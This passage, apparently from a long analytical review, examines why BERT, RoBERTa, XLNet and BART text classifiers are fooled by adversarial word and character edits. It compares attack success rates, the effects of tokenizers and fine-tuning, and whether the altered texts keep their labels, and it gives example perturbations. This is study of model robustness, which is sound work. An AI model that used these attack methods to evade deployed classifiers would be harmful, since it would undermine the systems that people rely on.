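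Length probably doesn't fully explain the drop, because accuracy falls much less on short film reviews. With three replaced words and 20 attempts, Chauhan and colleagues reduced BERT's accuracy on SST-2, whose sentences average 19 words, from 92.1% to 68.6%. On MultiNLI, the same limits reduced it from 82.7% to 26.0%. Three words are 27% of an 11-word hypothesis and 16% of a 19-word sentence, so the share replaced was about 1.7 times as large on MultiNLI, but the loss of accuracy was about 2.4 times as large.

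The choice of words also matters less on MultiNLI than on SST-2. XLNet's accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 85.0% to 41.1% when Chauhan and colleagues chose the three words at random, and to 28.6% when they chose important words. Random choice caused more than three quarters of the loss seen with important words, compared with about 62% on SST-2. Many reviews contain words that reveal little about the writer's opinion, whereas most content words in a hypothesis help determine whether the premise supports it.

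The entailment task requires comparing words across two sentences, so replacing a word can break a connection the prediction depends on. In one example from Chauhan and colleagues, the premise describes options with a strike price of $98, and the hypothesis is "The strike price could be $8". Changing "strike" to "shelling" changed XLNet's prediction from contradiction to neutral. The new hypothesis no longer clearly refers to the price in the premise, so the contradiction is less clear.

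In these attacks, accuracy fell most on pairs labelled as entailment. Chauhan and colleagues attribute this to word overlap, since a hypothesis that follows from its premise often repeats some of the premise's words. A synonym or misspelling removes part of that overlap. Naik and colleagues had found the same dependence in the best sentence-encoding network of 2017. They linked 29% of its errors to overlap, including entailment pairs that it classified as neutral because they shared few words.

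The stress test only partly supports this explanation. Adding "and true is true" to the hypothesis reduces the share of its words that also appear in the premise. BERT and XLNet then mostly mistook entailment for neutral, as the explanation predicts, but RoBERTa mostly made the opposite mistake. XLNet's accuracy also recovered almost completely when Aspillaga and colleagues repeated the phrase up to five times, even though each repetition reduced the overlap further. They conclude that low overlap alone does not distract these models. A single odd phrase may have lowered XLNet's accuracy because it resembled a real claim, while several repetitions were easier to identify as irrelevant.

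Attacks on the hypothesis reduce accuracy more than attacks on the premise. Adding one phrase to the hypothesis reduced the three models' accuracy by 18 to 26 points, whereas adding five copies of it to the premise reduced accuracy by less than three. Removing the premise reduced accuracy to about 35%, so the classifiers do use it. Crowdworkers wrote each hypothesis to have a particular relation to its premise, so the words that determine the label tend to be in the hypothesis. The premise is usually longer and may contain much that is irrelevant to the label.

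Because one word can change the correct answer, a good classifier must react to some one-word changes and ignore others. BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa do neither reliably. In another part of the stress test, each pair consists of a sentence and a copy with one word replaced by its opposite, such as "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". BERT recognised the contradiction in only 64.6% of the matched pairs, XLNet in 74.7% and RoBERTa in 63.9%. Some of the missed pairs have doubtful labels, since most annotators saw a contradiction in only 86% of the pairs that Naik and colleagues had them check.

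## Why are some of the four models easier to fool than others?

BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and BART have no fixed order of robustness. On IMDB, for example, RoBERTa kept more accuracy than BERT under TextFooler but less under PWWS. Any gap is also hard to explain because the models differ in several ways at once. BERT and RoBERTa differ in tokenizer, amount of pretraining text, batch size and pretraining task. To isolate one cause, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in that respect and attack both. They have come close to doing this for the tokenizer and parts of fine-tuning, but hardly at all for the other possible causes.

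### Rankings under random changes

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) compared the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet with ELMo, an older recurrent model that builds each word's vector from its characters. They fine-tuned each model for five tasks: sorting questions by type, judging the sentiment of film reviews, finding names in news stories, scoring the similarity of two sentences, and answering questions. They then altered the test texts at random, without using the models to choose the changes. Seven kinds of change affected characters, including typos, common misspellings and changes of letter case. Another seven affected words, including synonyms, deletions, repetitions and changes of word order or verb tense.

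The table gives accuracy on the sentiment task with one change per text. Moradi and Samwald describe this benchmark as having five classes, but scores above 90% are typical of its two-class version.

| Change | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 94.0% | 93.1% | 87.6% |
| Characters (average of seven kinds) | 74.7% | 75.6% | 76.0% | 76.4% |
| Synonym | 67.5% | 74.2% | 74.1% | 73.1% |
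| Word deleted | 73.7% | 74.5% | 74.7% | 72.0% |
| Word order changed | 76.4% | 77.5% | 83.8% | 65.9% |
| Word repeated | 87.6% | 90.1% | 88.5% | 80.6% |
| Verb tense changed | 90.1% | 88.6% | 89.3% | 82.9% |

RoBERTa had the highest overall scores on both unaltered and altered text, but under character changes it lost more points than any other model on four of the five tasks. Averaged over all five, it lost 14.3 points, compared with 13.7 for XLNet, 13.5 for BERT and 9.4 for ELMo. Although ELMo lost the least, it scored about the same as the others on text with character changes. The models' average scores ranged from 85.8 to 91.8 on unaltered text, but only from 76.3 to 77.4 after the changes.

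Moradi and Samwald attribute ELMo's advantage to its use of characters, which lets it recognise parts of a misspelt word. This is plausible, but ELMo also differs from the transformers in architecture, size and pretraining. It lost this advantage when word order was changed, scoring lowest on four of the five tasks.

Character changes reduced scores more than word changes did. With one change per text, BERT lost an average of 13.5 points to character changes and 9.9 to word changes over the five tasks. With up to four changes, it lost 17.3 and 14.6. But the average for word changes includes several mild ones. Repeating a word or changing a verb's tense lowered BERT's score on the sentiment task by at most five points, while replacing a word with a synonym lowered it by 25, more than six of the seven kinds of character change did.

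### Why a directed search can reverse the ranking

An attacker has no reason to use the mild changes, so the average harm of a kind of edit matters less than the harm of the worst edit available. Suppose that a random typo causes an error 15% of the time and a random synonym only 5% of the time. An attacker who can test 5 typos but 50 synonyms succeeds with probabilities of

1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 56% and 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

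The numbers are invented, and the calculation wrongly assumes that attempts are independent, but it shows how the weaker kind of edit can produce the stronger attack. TextFooler tests up to 50 substitutes for a word, while DeepWordBug does little more than misspell it. When Charmer searched character edits as thoroughly, it overtook the word-level attacks again.

*Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models* (Vitorino, Maia and Praça, 2024) tested three directed attacks on five classifiers for Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, the benchmark other studies call MR. The attacks were BERT-Attack, the character-level search by Pruthi and colleagues (the typo attack), and CheckList, which replaces words only with options from a prepared list.

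| Model | BERT-Attack (words) | Typo attack (characters) | CheckList (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| RoBERTa | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| XLNet | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| DistilBERT | 100% | 50% | 30% |
| ALBERT | 90% | 80% | 10% |

The figures are the share of texts that each model misclassified. BERT-Attack fooled every model more often than the typo attack did, the opposite of the ranking under random changes. It also used fewer queries, about 85 to 135 per successfully attacked text compared with 339 to 381, so the number of attempts doesn't explain its lead. The typo attack's strict rules on edits probably held it back. It changed fewer words, 1.6 to 1.8 on average compared with 2.4 to 3.1.

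The differences between models are less certain than the differences between attacks. All 15 rates are multiples of ten, and Vitorino and colleagues give no sample size, so they either attacked very few texts or rounded heavily. With ten texts per model, RoBERTa's 20-point advantage over BERT would be a difference of two texts, and chance alone would produce a gap that large almost half the time. XLNet's weakness against typos would come from a difference of four texts.

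A word-level attack on the same benchmark provides some evidence that XLNet is easier to fool. *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (2022) lists TextFooler success rates of 95.2% against XLNet and 88.7% against BERT. The attack also needed slightly fewer queries and replacements against XLNet. On MultiNLI, however, XLNet was about as robust as BERT.

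Whether BERT or RoBERTa appears easier to fool may depend on where the attack gets its substitute words. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) found BERT easier to fool than RoBERTa with A2T, which takes near-synonyms from a table of word vectors. RoBERTa was easier to fool with A2T-MLM, a version that takes substitutes from a masked language model, as BERT-Attack does. A possible reason is that words proposed by BERT hardly change the vectors inside a BERT classifier, which Garg and Ramakrishnan suggested as an explanation for BAE's weak results against BERT.

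Other results only partly fit this pattern. BERT-Attack succeeded more often against RoBERTa than against BERT on MultiNLI, as the explanation predicts, but Vitorino and colleagues found the reverse on film reviews. PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet rather than a language model, yet it did more damage to RoBERTa on IMDB. The source of the substitutes could therefore be one of several influences.

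### Tokenizer and letter case

The tokenizer is the cause that researchers have come closest to isolating. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 text-generating models with the same architecture, starting weights and mix of training data but different tokenizers. One uses multilingual BERT's tokenizer, which, like BERT's, uses the WordPiece method. Another uses the tokenizer of GPT-2, the text-generating model from which RoBERTa and BART took their tokenizers.

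The models were tested on about 5,000 multiple-choice items in five languages. The original questions were so easy that more than 70% of the models answered each one correctly. Native speakers then altered them in ways that occur in ordinary use, such as typing Turkish on an English keyboard or replacing a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter.

The models with two unusual tokenizers, ByT5's and TokenMonster, were substantially more robust than those with standard subword tokenizers. ByT5's tokenizer splits text into single bytes, so a typo changes only a few tokens. TokenMonster looks ahead before deciding where to split. More training text can't explain the ByT5 model's robustness, because the training budget was a fixed number of tokens and byte tokens are short. The ByT5 model learned from about 100 GB of text, while the model with Gemma-2's tokenizer learned from 471 GB.

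These results show that changing only the tokenizer can change how well a model handles natural noise. They don't establish how much of the gap between BERT and RoBERTa under attack comes from their tokenizers, because the models tested generate text instead of being fine-tuned as classifiers, and nobody searched for the most damaging edits.

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, offer an explanation of why tokenizers matter more for characters than for words. They studied nine sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a vector that should be close to the vectors of sentences with similar meanings. They either deleted random words or replaced random characters, and fitted each model's score ρ with the curve

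ρ(ε) / ρ(0) = A·e^(−kε) + (1 − A),

where ε is the share of words or characters affected and k is the rate at which the score decays. A was close to 1 for all nine models, so k alone describes how fragile each one is.

For deleted words, k ranged from 1.41 to 1.57, so every model kept about 86% of its score when a tenth of the words were deleted. For replaced characters, k ranged from 5.68 to 8.70, so with a tenth of the characters replaced, the most robust model would keep about 57% of its score and the least robust about 42%.

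Deleting a word only removes its tokens, whereas a typo can split the word into several new ones. At the same rate of damage, character noise changed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as deleting words did. Under character noise, models that share a tokenizer also differed much less from one another than models with different tokenizers. But the number of changed tokens isn't the only factor. When Tao and colleagues kept that number equal, removing an important word altered a sentence's vector more than misspelling one did.

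The tokenizer is therefore a likelier cause of differences between the four classifiers under character-level attacks than under word-level ones. It can't be the only cause even under character-level attacks, since DistilBERT shares BERT's tokenizer but was easier to fool with DeepWordBug on IMDB.

BERT comes in a cased version and an uncased one, which converts text to lower case and removes accents before cutting it into pieces. Changing capitals therefore has no effect on the uncased version, and an accented look-alike such as "à" becomes an ordinary "a". Moradi and Samwald used the cased version, and random changes of case lowered its sentiment accuracy from 92.2% to 76.7%. RoBERTa and XLNet, which also distinguish capitals, lost 14 to 16 points. The uncased BERT would have lost nothing, so whether BERT looks more or less robust than RoBERTa can depend on which version is tested. The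 uncased version would lose this advantage against an attacker who uses only lower-case letters without accents.

### Amount of pretraining data

RoBERTa and XLNet were trained on about ten times as much text as BERT. Moradi and Samwald suggest that this makes them more robust to synonyms, presumably because a larger collection contains more examples of rare words. On the sentiment task, synonym substitution lowered RoBERTa's score by 20 points, XLNet's by 19 and BERT's by 25. The gap between BERT and the other two was similar in question classification and a little smaller in question answering.

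The other two tasks, finding names and scoring similarity, don't support this explanation, because BERT lost slightly less on them than RoBERTa and XLNet did. ELMo also lost only 15 points on sentiment and 10 on question types, although it was pretrained on much less text than RoBERTa. Each synonym score comes from 200 texts that annotators had checked by hand, so its margin of error is about six points.

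Common misspellings, taken from a list on Wikipedia, lowered sentiment accuracy by 30.2 points for BERT, 30.0 for RoBERTa and 27.5 for XLNet, more than any other character change did for these models. Web pages contain many such misspellings, so pretraining on more web text might also be expected to help here. But including a misspelling in the pretraining text is apparently not enough to make a classifier treat it like the correct word.

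Nobody appears to have trained one of these models on different amounts of text and then attacked the resulting classifiers, so the effect of the extra data can't be separated from the effects of the other changes that came with it.

### Pretraining task

XLNet's tolerance of changed word order is the clearest result that might come from a pretraining task. When Moradi and Samwald rearranged a few neighbouring words, XLNet scored highest on all five of their tasks. On the sentiment task it lost 9.3 points, compared with 15.8 for BERT and 16.5 for RoBERTa. Moradi and Samwald suggest that XLNet benefits from learning to predict words in random orders.

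This explanation is uncertain because XLNet's pretraining changes only the order of prediction and never trains the model on scrambled sentences. Predicting from many different sets of known words might make the model depend less on a word's immediate neighbours, but the experiment doesn't test that. The result is also weak evidence about the attacks in this comparison, which replace or misspell words without moving them.

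Fine-tuning can remove some of the differences between models that come from pretraining. In a second experiment, Tao and colleagues measured how quickly similarity scores fell as words were removed, using eight models with different pretraining methods, including BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The decay rates ranged from 2.1 to 9.7. They then gave all eight models the same contrastive training, which moves the vectors of related sentences closer together and those of unrelated sentences further apart. Afterwards, the rates ranged from 1.41 to 1.57.

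The same training also reduced the differences between the models under character noise, but by a much smaller proportion than for deleted words. The average spread between their curves fell from 29.7% to 13.0% under character noise, and from 14.3% to 2.8% for deleted words. Tao and colleagues conclude that the training objective determines how a model responds to missing words, and that the tokenizer causes the remaining differences when characters change. Fine-tuning a classifier may not have the same effect, because it uses labels rather than pairs of related sentences. If it does, differences in pretraining should matter little under word-level attacks.

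### Do models that notice a change find it harder to ignore?

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, proposed a more general explanation. They suggest that a model which quickly learns to detect a kind of change is worse at ignoring it. They call the speed of this learning "learnability" and measure it as follows:

1. Give every training text a random label, 0 or 1, so that the content says nothing about the label.
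2. Apply the change, for instance keyboard typos, to each text labelled 1 with probability p. The change is now the only clue to the label.
3. Train the model on these texts.
4. Test it on texts labelled 1, once with the change and once without. Learnability is the difference between the two accuracies.

The difference reaches 1 when the model learns to label every changed text 1 and every unchanged text 0. All the models did this when p was 1, so the informative cases are those with a small p. In a training set of 25,000 texts, p = 0.01 gives only about 125 examples of the change. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with eight values of p between 0.001 and 1 and combined the results into one score.

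They measured robustness separately, by training BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and a recurrent network on normal data with the true labels. They then recorded how far each model's accuracy fell on texts altered by eight kinds of random change. The rank correlation between learnability and robustness was −0.64 on IMDB, −0.82 on Yelp reviews and −0.70 on pairs of questions. The table gives some of the learnability scores for IMDB.

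| Change | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard typos | 1.79 | 1.37 | 1.59 |
| Shuffled words | 1.77 | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Random capitals | 1.72 | 1.52 | 1.58 |
| Look-alike letters | 1.90 | 1.92 | 1.82 |
| Digits and letters in place of similar letters | 1.82 | 2.16 | 1.82 |
| Average of all eight changes | 1.67 | 1.64 | 1.63 |

The averages for the three transformers are almost equal, so the hypothesis explains which changes do most harm better than it explains which model is weakest. It predicts that typos harm BERT most and RoBERTa least. That was the order in the MultiNLI stress test by Aspillaga and colleagues, but in Moradi and Samwald's sentiment test, neighbouring-key typos harmed RoBERTa most and BERT least. XLNet also learned to detect shuffled words almost as quickly as BERT, which makes XLNet's tolerance of changed word order harder to explain.

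Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that learnability causes fragility. A change that breaks many words into unfamiliar pieces is probably easy for a model to detect and also makes the text hard to classify, so the tokenizer could explain both learnability and fragility. They also used only random changes. An attacker who picks a different substitute for each text may leave no common pattern for a model to detect.

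### Model size

Larger models are not consistently harder to fool. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned the smaller and larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa to detect hate speech, political bias and gender bias. They attacked each classifier with TextFooler and A2T. Averaged over the three tasks and both attacks, the success rates were:

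| Model | Parameters | Fine-tuned on the task only | Fine-tuned on a related task first |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 46.5% | 53.0% |
| BERT, large | 340 million | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 41.5% | 49.0% |
| RoBERTa, large | 355 million | 40.6% | 44.7% |

Turbal and colleagues state that the attack success rate without the extra fine-tuning stage fell as BERT and RoBERTa became larger. Their figures show this only for RoBERTa, where the difference is less than one point. The larger BERT was easier to fool than the smaller one on all three tasks. Model size more clearly influenced the effect of the extra stage, which raised the success rate by 6 to 8 points for the smaller models and 2 to 4 for the larger ones.

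RoBERTa was harder to fool than BERT at both sizes, by 5 and 9 points. This is fairly good evidence of a real difference, since the models had the same tasks, training procedure and attacks. But TextFooler and A2T both take their near-synonyms from word vectors, and RoBERTa tends to do well against such attacks. The comparison also doesn't show whether models with billions of parameters are more robust, because developers usually adapt them differently.

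### Fine-tuning

Two classifiers built from the same pretrained model can differ in robustness because developers fine-tuned them differently. Turbal and colleagues added a stage of fine-tuning on 12,000 texts from a related task before fine-tuning on 600 texts from the target task. The added stage usually increased the attack success rate, even when it improved accuracy on unaltered texts. The smaller BERT became one percentage point more accurate at detecting gender bias, while the success rate of attacks on it rose from 43.6% to 55.8%.

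The new layer that converts a model's output into labels may also make the model easier to fool. It starts with random weights, and training it can disturb what the model learned in pretraining. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) reports that a RoBERTa classifier with fewer random weights was about 8% more robust than the usual design. The paper also proposes avoiding a new layer by having the model fill in a blank with a word that stands for the label, which is closer to its pretraining task.

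In *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) examined how repeated fine-tuning affected models published on Hugging Face. They chose ten pairs of published classifiers, the second in each pair fine-tuned from the first, and attacked both with six methods on 100 texts from each of four review benchmarks. The later model was easier to fool in all eight pairs with a BERT-type architecture, by an average of 16.8 percentage points, but harder to fool in the two pairs based on ELECTRA.

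The abstract gives the average increase after fine-tuning as 12.6%, and the introduction gives the same figure for BERT-type models alone. The smaller figure would be consistent with an average over all ten pairs if the success rate against the ELECTRA models fell by about four points.

ELECTRA is trained to identify which words in a sentence are original and which a small network has replaced. Qin and colleagues suggest that this training resembles a word-level attack and so prepares the model for one. The learnability hypothesis implies the opposite, since a model trained to detect replaced words should be less able to ignore them. No one has tested either explanation directly on ELECTRA, and two pairs are too few to establish a pattern.

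A more serious problem is that Qin and colleagues attacked all the models with English reviews, although many were built for something else. One of the two largest increases, over 30 points, came from a pair whose first model detects hate speech in English tweets and whose second detects harassment in Spanish. The other, over 35 points, came from a financial sentiment model retrained to recognise environmental, social and governance topics. Such models' predictions on English film reviews could be unstable because the texts and labels differ from those they were trained on, even if fine-tuning doesn't weaken a classifier on its intended task. Turbal and colleagues' smaller increases are better evidence because they tested each classifier on the task they had trained it for.

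Poor fine-tuning may also explain the most striking contrast between BERT and RoBERTa. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) reports attack success rates of 93.75% against BERT and 0% against RoBERTa. The BERT figure comes from a test on 100 short film-review sentences. BERT classified 48 of them correctly before the attack, and TextFooler then fooled it on 45 of those. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on this two-class task, and a properly fine-tuned BERT scores above 90%, so the answers that TextFooler changed were probably little better than guesses.

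The RoBERTa figure comes from a different attack on a different task. Gidatkar and colleagues used BERT-Attack on 20 questions from SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark. RoBERTa answered seven correctly, and the attack failed on all seven. An attack with a 35% success rate would fail on all seven about one time in 20, so the true success rate could be well above zero. Another table in the paper gives RoBERTa's accuracy before the attack as 20% instead of 35% (seven of 20). The contrast therefore provides almost no evidence about the two architectures, and the RoBERTa result conflicts with the MultiNLI tests, in which BERT-Attack fooled RoBERTa almost every time.

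### Encoder and decoder

BART's design is the least tested of the proposed causes. A misspelt or replaced word enters BART twice, once through the encoder and once through the decoder, which might increase its influence. But the decoder also attends to the encoder's output for the whole text, which might help it recover the word's meaning. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests either possibility.

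The closest evidence comes from T5, which, like BART, has an encoder and a decoder. Tao and colleagues trained T5's encoder and seven other models in the same way, and its decay rate for deleted words was nearly the same as those of BERT and RoBERTa. Training the encoder alongside a decoder therefore made little lasting difference in that test. But Tao and colleagues used only T5's encoder, whereas a BART classifier predicts the label from the decoder's output.

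Gidatkar and colleagues attacked Flan-T5, a complete encoder-decoder model, and report that TextFooler never succeeded. This result is as weak as the one for RoBERTa, because Flan-T5's clean accuracy was only 35% and they appear to have attacked just seven texts, based on the query counts.

Comparing BART with RoBERTa would be more informative than comparing it with BERT. BART and RoBERTa share a tokenizer and pretraining text, so they differ mainly in their pretraining task and in BART's decoder. Researchers could separate the effects of these two differences by fine-tuning BART's encoder on its own and attacking both it and the full model. Both would have the same pretraining, so a consistent gap between them would suggest that the decoder is responsible.

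## Do the altered texts still deserve their original labels?

An attack exposes a mistake only if the altered text should still get its original label. Otherwise the classifier may be right to change its answer, and scoring that change as an error understates its accuracy. Jin and colleagues checked this for TextFooler with 100 film-review sentences from MR and 100 entailment pairs from SNLI. Two native English speakers labelled the original and altered versions, shuffled together. The two versions received the same label for 92% of the review sentences and 85% of the entailment pairs. TextFooler had altered the review sentences to fool a recurrent network, so only the SNLI figure concerns BERT.

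Let v be the share of successful attacks that keep the correct label. Counting only those as errors gives

corrected accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate × v).

TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on SNLI from 89.4% to 4.0%, a success rate of 95.5%. With v = 0.85, the corrected accuracy is 16.8%, still far below the 33% expected from guessing. This correction probably overstates BERT's accuracy, because the formula counts every invalid text as a failed attack. An attacker who rejected that text might have found another that kept the label.

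### Keeping the label and keeping the meaning

Jin and colleagues also asked whether each altered sentence was similar to the original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The averages were 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, object to this question because people may call two sentences similar just because they differ by a few words. They asked instead whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the minimum. TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28, and those of GeneticAttack, an evolutionary attack, averaged 2.70.

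In one MR review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction switched from positive to negative, and many readers would also label the altered review negative. In half of TextFooler's examples, a grammar checker also found more errors in the altered text than in the original.

A change of meaning doesn't always change the label. If an edit changes what a glowing review praises, the review is still positive. So most labels can still be correct even if Hauser and colleagues are right that nearly all the attacks they analysed changed the meaning. The correct label can also change while the meaning stays the same. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" would have this effect.

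Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran a much larger test of labels in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*. They attacked DistilBERT classifiers for IMDB, MR and Yelp with nine word-level attacks and showed 378 adults more than 3,000 original and altered texts. The table gives the share of texts whose sentiment participants labelled correctly.

| Attack | Method | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
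| BAE | Words from a masked language model | 55.4% |
| CLARE | Words from a masked language model | 55.4% |
| Particle swarm | Evolutionary search | 63.5% |
| BERT-Attack | Words from a masked language model | 71.1% |
| PWWS | Replaces one word at a time | 74.8% |
| Faster version of GeneticAttack | Evolutionary search | 84.2% |
| TextFooler | Replaces one word at a time | 85.9% |
| Kuleshov and colleagues' attack | Replaces one word at a time | 86.8% |
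| IGA | Evolutionary search | 87.5% |
| All altered texts | | 71.9% |
| Original texts | | 88.8% |

When readers labelled the sentiment of texts altered by BAE and CLARE, their accuracy was close to that of guessing between two labels, probably because masked language models can suggest words of the opposite sentiment. For the last four attacks in the table, readers' accuracy didn't differ significantly from their accuracy on the original texts. GeneticAttack was rated worse than TextFooler at preserving meaning, but readers recognised the sentiment about equally well in texts altered by TextFooler and by the faster version of GeneticAttack.

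Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class. That overstates the effect of the attacks, since participants also disagreed with the official label on 11% of the originals. Suppose that people misread altered texts as often as originals, and let c be the share of altered texts whose correct label has flipped. Then

0.888(1 − c) + 0.112c = 0.719,

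which gives c ≈ 22% for all the attacks together, 4% for TextFooler and 43% for BAE. If the texts became ambiguous instead of flipping, and people guessed, the shares would be twice as large.

For TextFooler, v therefore lies between 0.86, the raw figure, and 0.96. The after-attack accuracy of 13.6% that Jin and colleagues report for BERT on IMDB would rise to 24% with the lower value and 17% with the higher one. These are rough estimates, because the survey figures combine three benchmarks and come from a different victim model. The original labels may be more likely to remain correct on IMDB than on the shorter texts, since TextFooler changes a smaller share of each review.

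On short reviews, the results can be much worse. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) attacked a recurrent network on Yelp reviews of at most 50 tokens and had crowdworkers judge 50 altered reviews per attack. Workers gave the original label to 86% of the unaltered reviews, but to only 69% of those altered by TextFooler, and gave the opposite label to 21%. For a version of HotFlip that replaces whole words, the figures were 57% and 27%. Their paper, *Elephant in the Room*, argues that these attacks "cheat" by reversing the sentiment itself. This is plausible for short restaurant reviews, whose sentiment often depends on a word or two such as "awesome" or "awful". With 50 reviews, the margin of error for TextFooler's 69% is about 13 points.

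### Entailment labels are easier to change

Replacing a word with a slightly narrower or broader one rarely changes the sentiment of a review, but it can change an entailment label. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the premise is "a kid with red hat is running" and the hypothesis is "a kid is running". Changing "kid" to "girl" in the hypothesis changes the correct label from entailment to neutral, because the child could be a boy.

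A hypothesis follows from a premise only if the premise guarantees everything in it. Replacing "kid" with "girl" adds the information that the child is female, and the reverse replacement removes it. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so both replacements get the same score, and a minimum word similarity cannot allow one and forbid the other. The attacker would need a test that depends on the direction of the replacement.

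Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, estimated how often attacks change the correct label on MultiNLI. They fine-tuned 19 models, including RoBERTa but not BERT, and ran five attacks on 100 pairs. GPT-4 decided the correct label of each altered pair. Averaged over the models, the label changed in about 40% of pairs for three of the attacks. These must be TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS, since the label changed more often for BAE and less often for DeepWordBug. On AG News, where the labels are news topics, the rates ranged from 11% to 32%.

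Gupta and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 itself was wrong 10% to 20% of the time. If a share e of the unchanged labels looked changed because of such errors, and no errors went the other way, the true rate would be

(0.40 − e) / (1 − e),

or 33% for e = 0.1 and 25% for e = 0.2. The lower figure is closer to the 20% of labels that human judges rejected in Chauhan and colleagues' study of a different attack.

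These rates allow a rough correction of the 9.6% accuracy that Jin and colleagues reported for BERT on the matched MultiNLI set. If a quarter of TextFooler's successful attacks changed the correct label, the corrected accuracy is about 28%. If 40% did, it is about 40%. BERT still loses at least 45 of its original 85 points, but invalid labels could account for 19 to 30 points of the reported fall. On IMDB, the same kind of correction reduces the fall by only about 3 to 11 points.

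### How many attacks survive stricter rules?

Morris and colleagues tested what an attacker could achieve by looking only for good substitutes, which correcting the figures afterwards doesn't show. They kept TextFooler's search but raised the minimum similarity of words and whole texts to levels that matched human ratings of meaning, and rejected candidates that failed a grammar check. The success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. At the lower rate, a classifier with 90% clean accuracy would still have at least 72% accuracy under attack.

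Some of the remaining altered texts clearly deserve their original labels. Replacing "film" with "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" changed BERT's prediction, though it didn't alter the review's sentiment. The large drop also fits Hou and colleagues' AG News experiments, in which raising the minimum word similarity greatly increased accuracy under attack.

The stricter rules require preserved meaning and correct grammar, so they also reject clumsy texts that keep their sentiment. The drop therefore doesn't mean that most of TextFooler's original successes had the wrong label. An attack on a sentiment classifier only has to preserve the sentiment, so the damage from valid attacks probably lies between the original result and the stricter one.

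The rules for acceptable word changes also affect comparisons between attacks. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for GeneticAttack, but TextFooler was allowed to use replacement words less similar to the originals. When Morris and colleagues applied the same limits to both, GeneticAttack's search succeeded more often.

Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model*, applied a naturalness rule to both kinds of edit. They trained BERT to distinguish altered texts from originals, and the attacker could use only texts that this detector rated less than 50% likely to be altered. The table shows the success rates against a BERT classifier without and with the rule.

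| Attack | Kind of edit | IMDB | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 74.2% → 23.2% | 76.8% → 25.2% |
| TextFooler | Words | 86.6% → 40.4% | 86.5% → 38.3% |
| BERT-Attack | Words | 87.5% → 18.9% | 89.8% → 15.2% |

DeepWordBug kept about a third of its success, more than BERT-Attack but less than TextFooler, so misspellings are not always the easiest edits to detect, even though a person would spot them at a glance. The rule also nearly removed the difference between BERT and RoBERTa on MR. TextFooler originally succeeded on 80.5% of texts against BERT and 67.6% against RoBERTa, but with the rule those rates fell to 35.2% and 36.3%. RoBERTa's advantage on that benchmark may have come mainly from resisting unnatural substitutes.

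A detector's score can't replace human judgement, because text that reads naturally can still have the wrong label. An attack that rewrites whole sentences changed the clearly positive "Seldom has a movie so closely matched the spirit of a man and his ..." to "There's rarely a film of a man and his job", which the detector scored as almost certainly genuine. The new sentence reads naturally, but it no longer praises anything.

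Gupta and colleagues combine the two concerns in a new definition of attack success. Let x be a text that the classifier F labels correctly as y, and let x′ be its altered version, whose correct label is y′. The attack succeeds only if

F(x′) ≠ y, y′ = y, and D(x′) = "real",

where D is a detector that tries to identify altered texts. The success rate is the share of originally correct texts that meet all three conditions. A detector that rejected everything would reduce the rate to zero, so Gupta and colleagues also report how often theirs rejected unaltered texts: 6.6% of the time on MultiNLI and 0.8% on AG News.

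Under the new measure, TextFooler's success rate against GPT-2 XL, a text-generating model fine-tuned for MultiNLI, fell from 94.9% to 6%. DeepWordBug's success rate fell by 51.5 percentage points on MultiNLI and 20.3 on AG News. Gupta and colleagues take these drops as evidence that earlier work exaggerated the attacks' success.

They are right that a changed label shouldn't count as an error, but the third condition concerns detection. If an altered text keeps its label and fools the classifier, the classifier has made a mistake whether or not a separate program catches it. The combined figure measures the security of a classifier with a particular detector. That detector had been trained on TextFooler's own examples, and the attacks were not designed to evade it. When Wang and colleagues required the attacker to get past a detector, TextFooler still succeeded on 38.3% of the MultiNLI pairs,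 although the detector and victim classifier were different.

### Misspellings by the same standard

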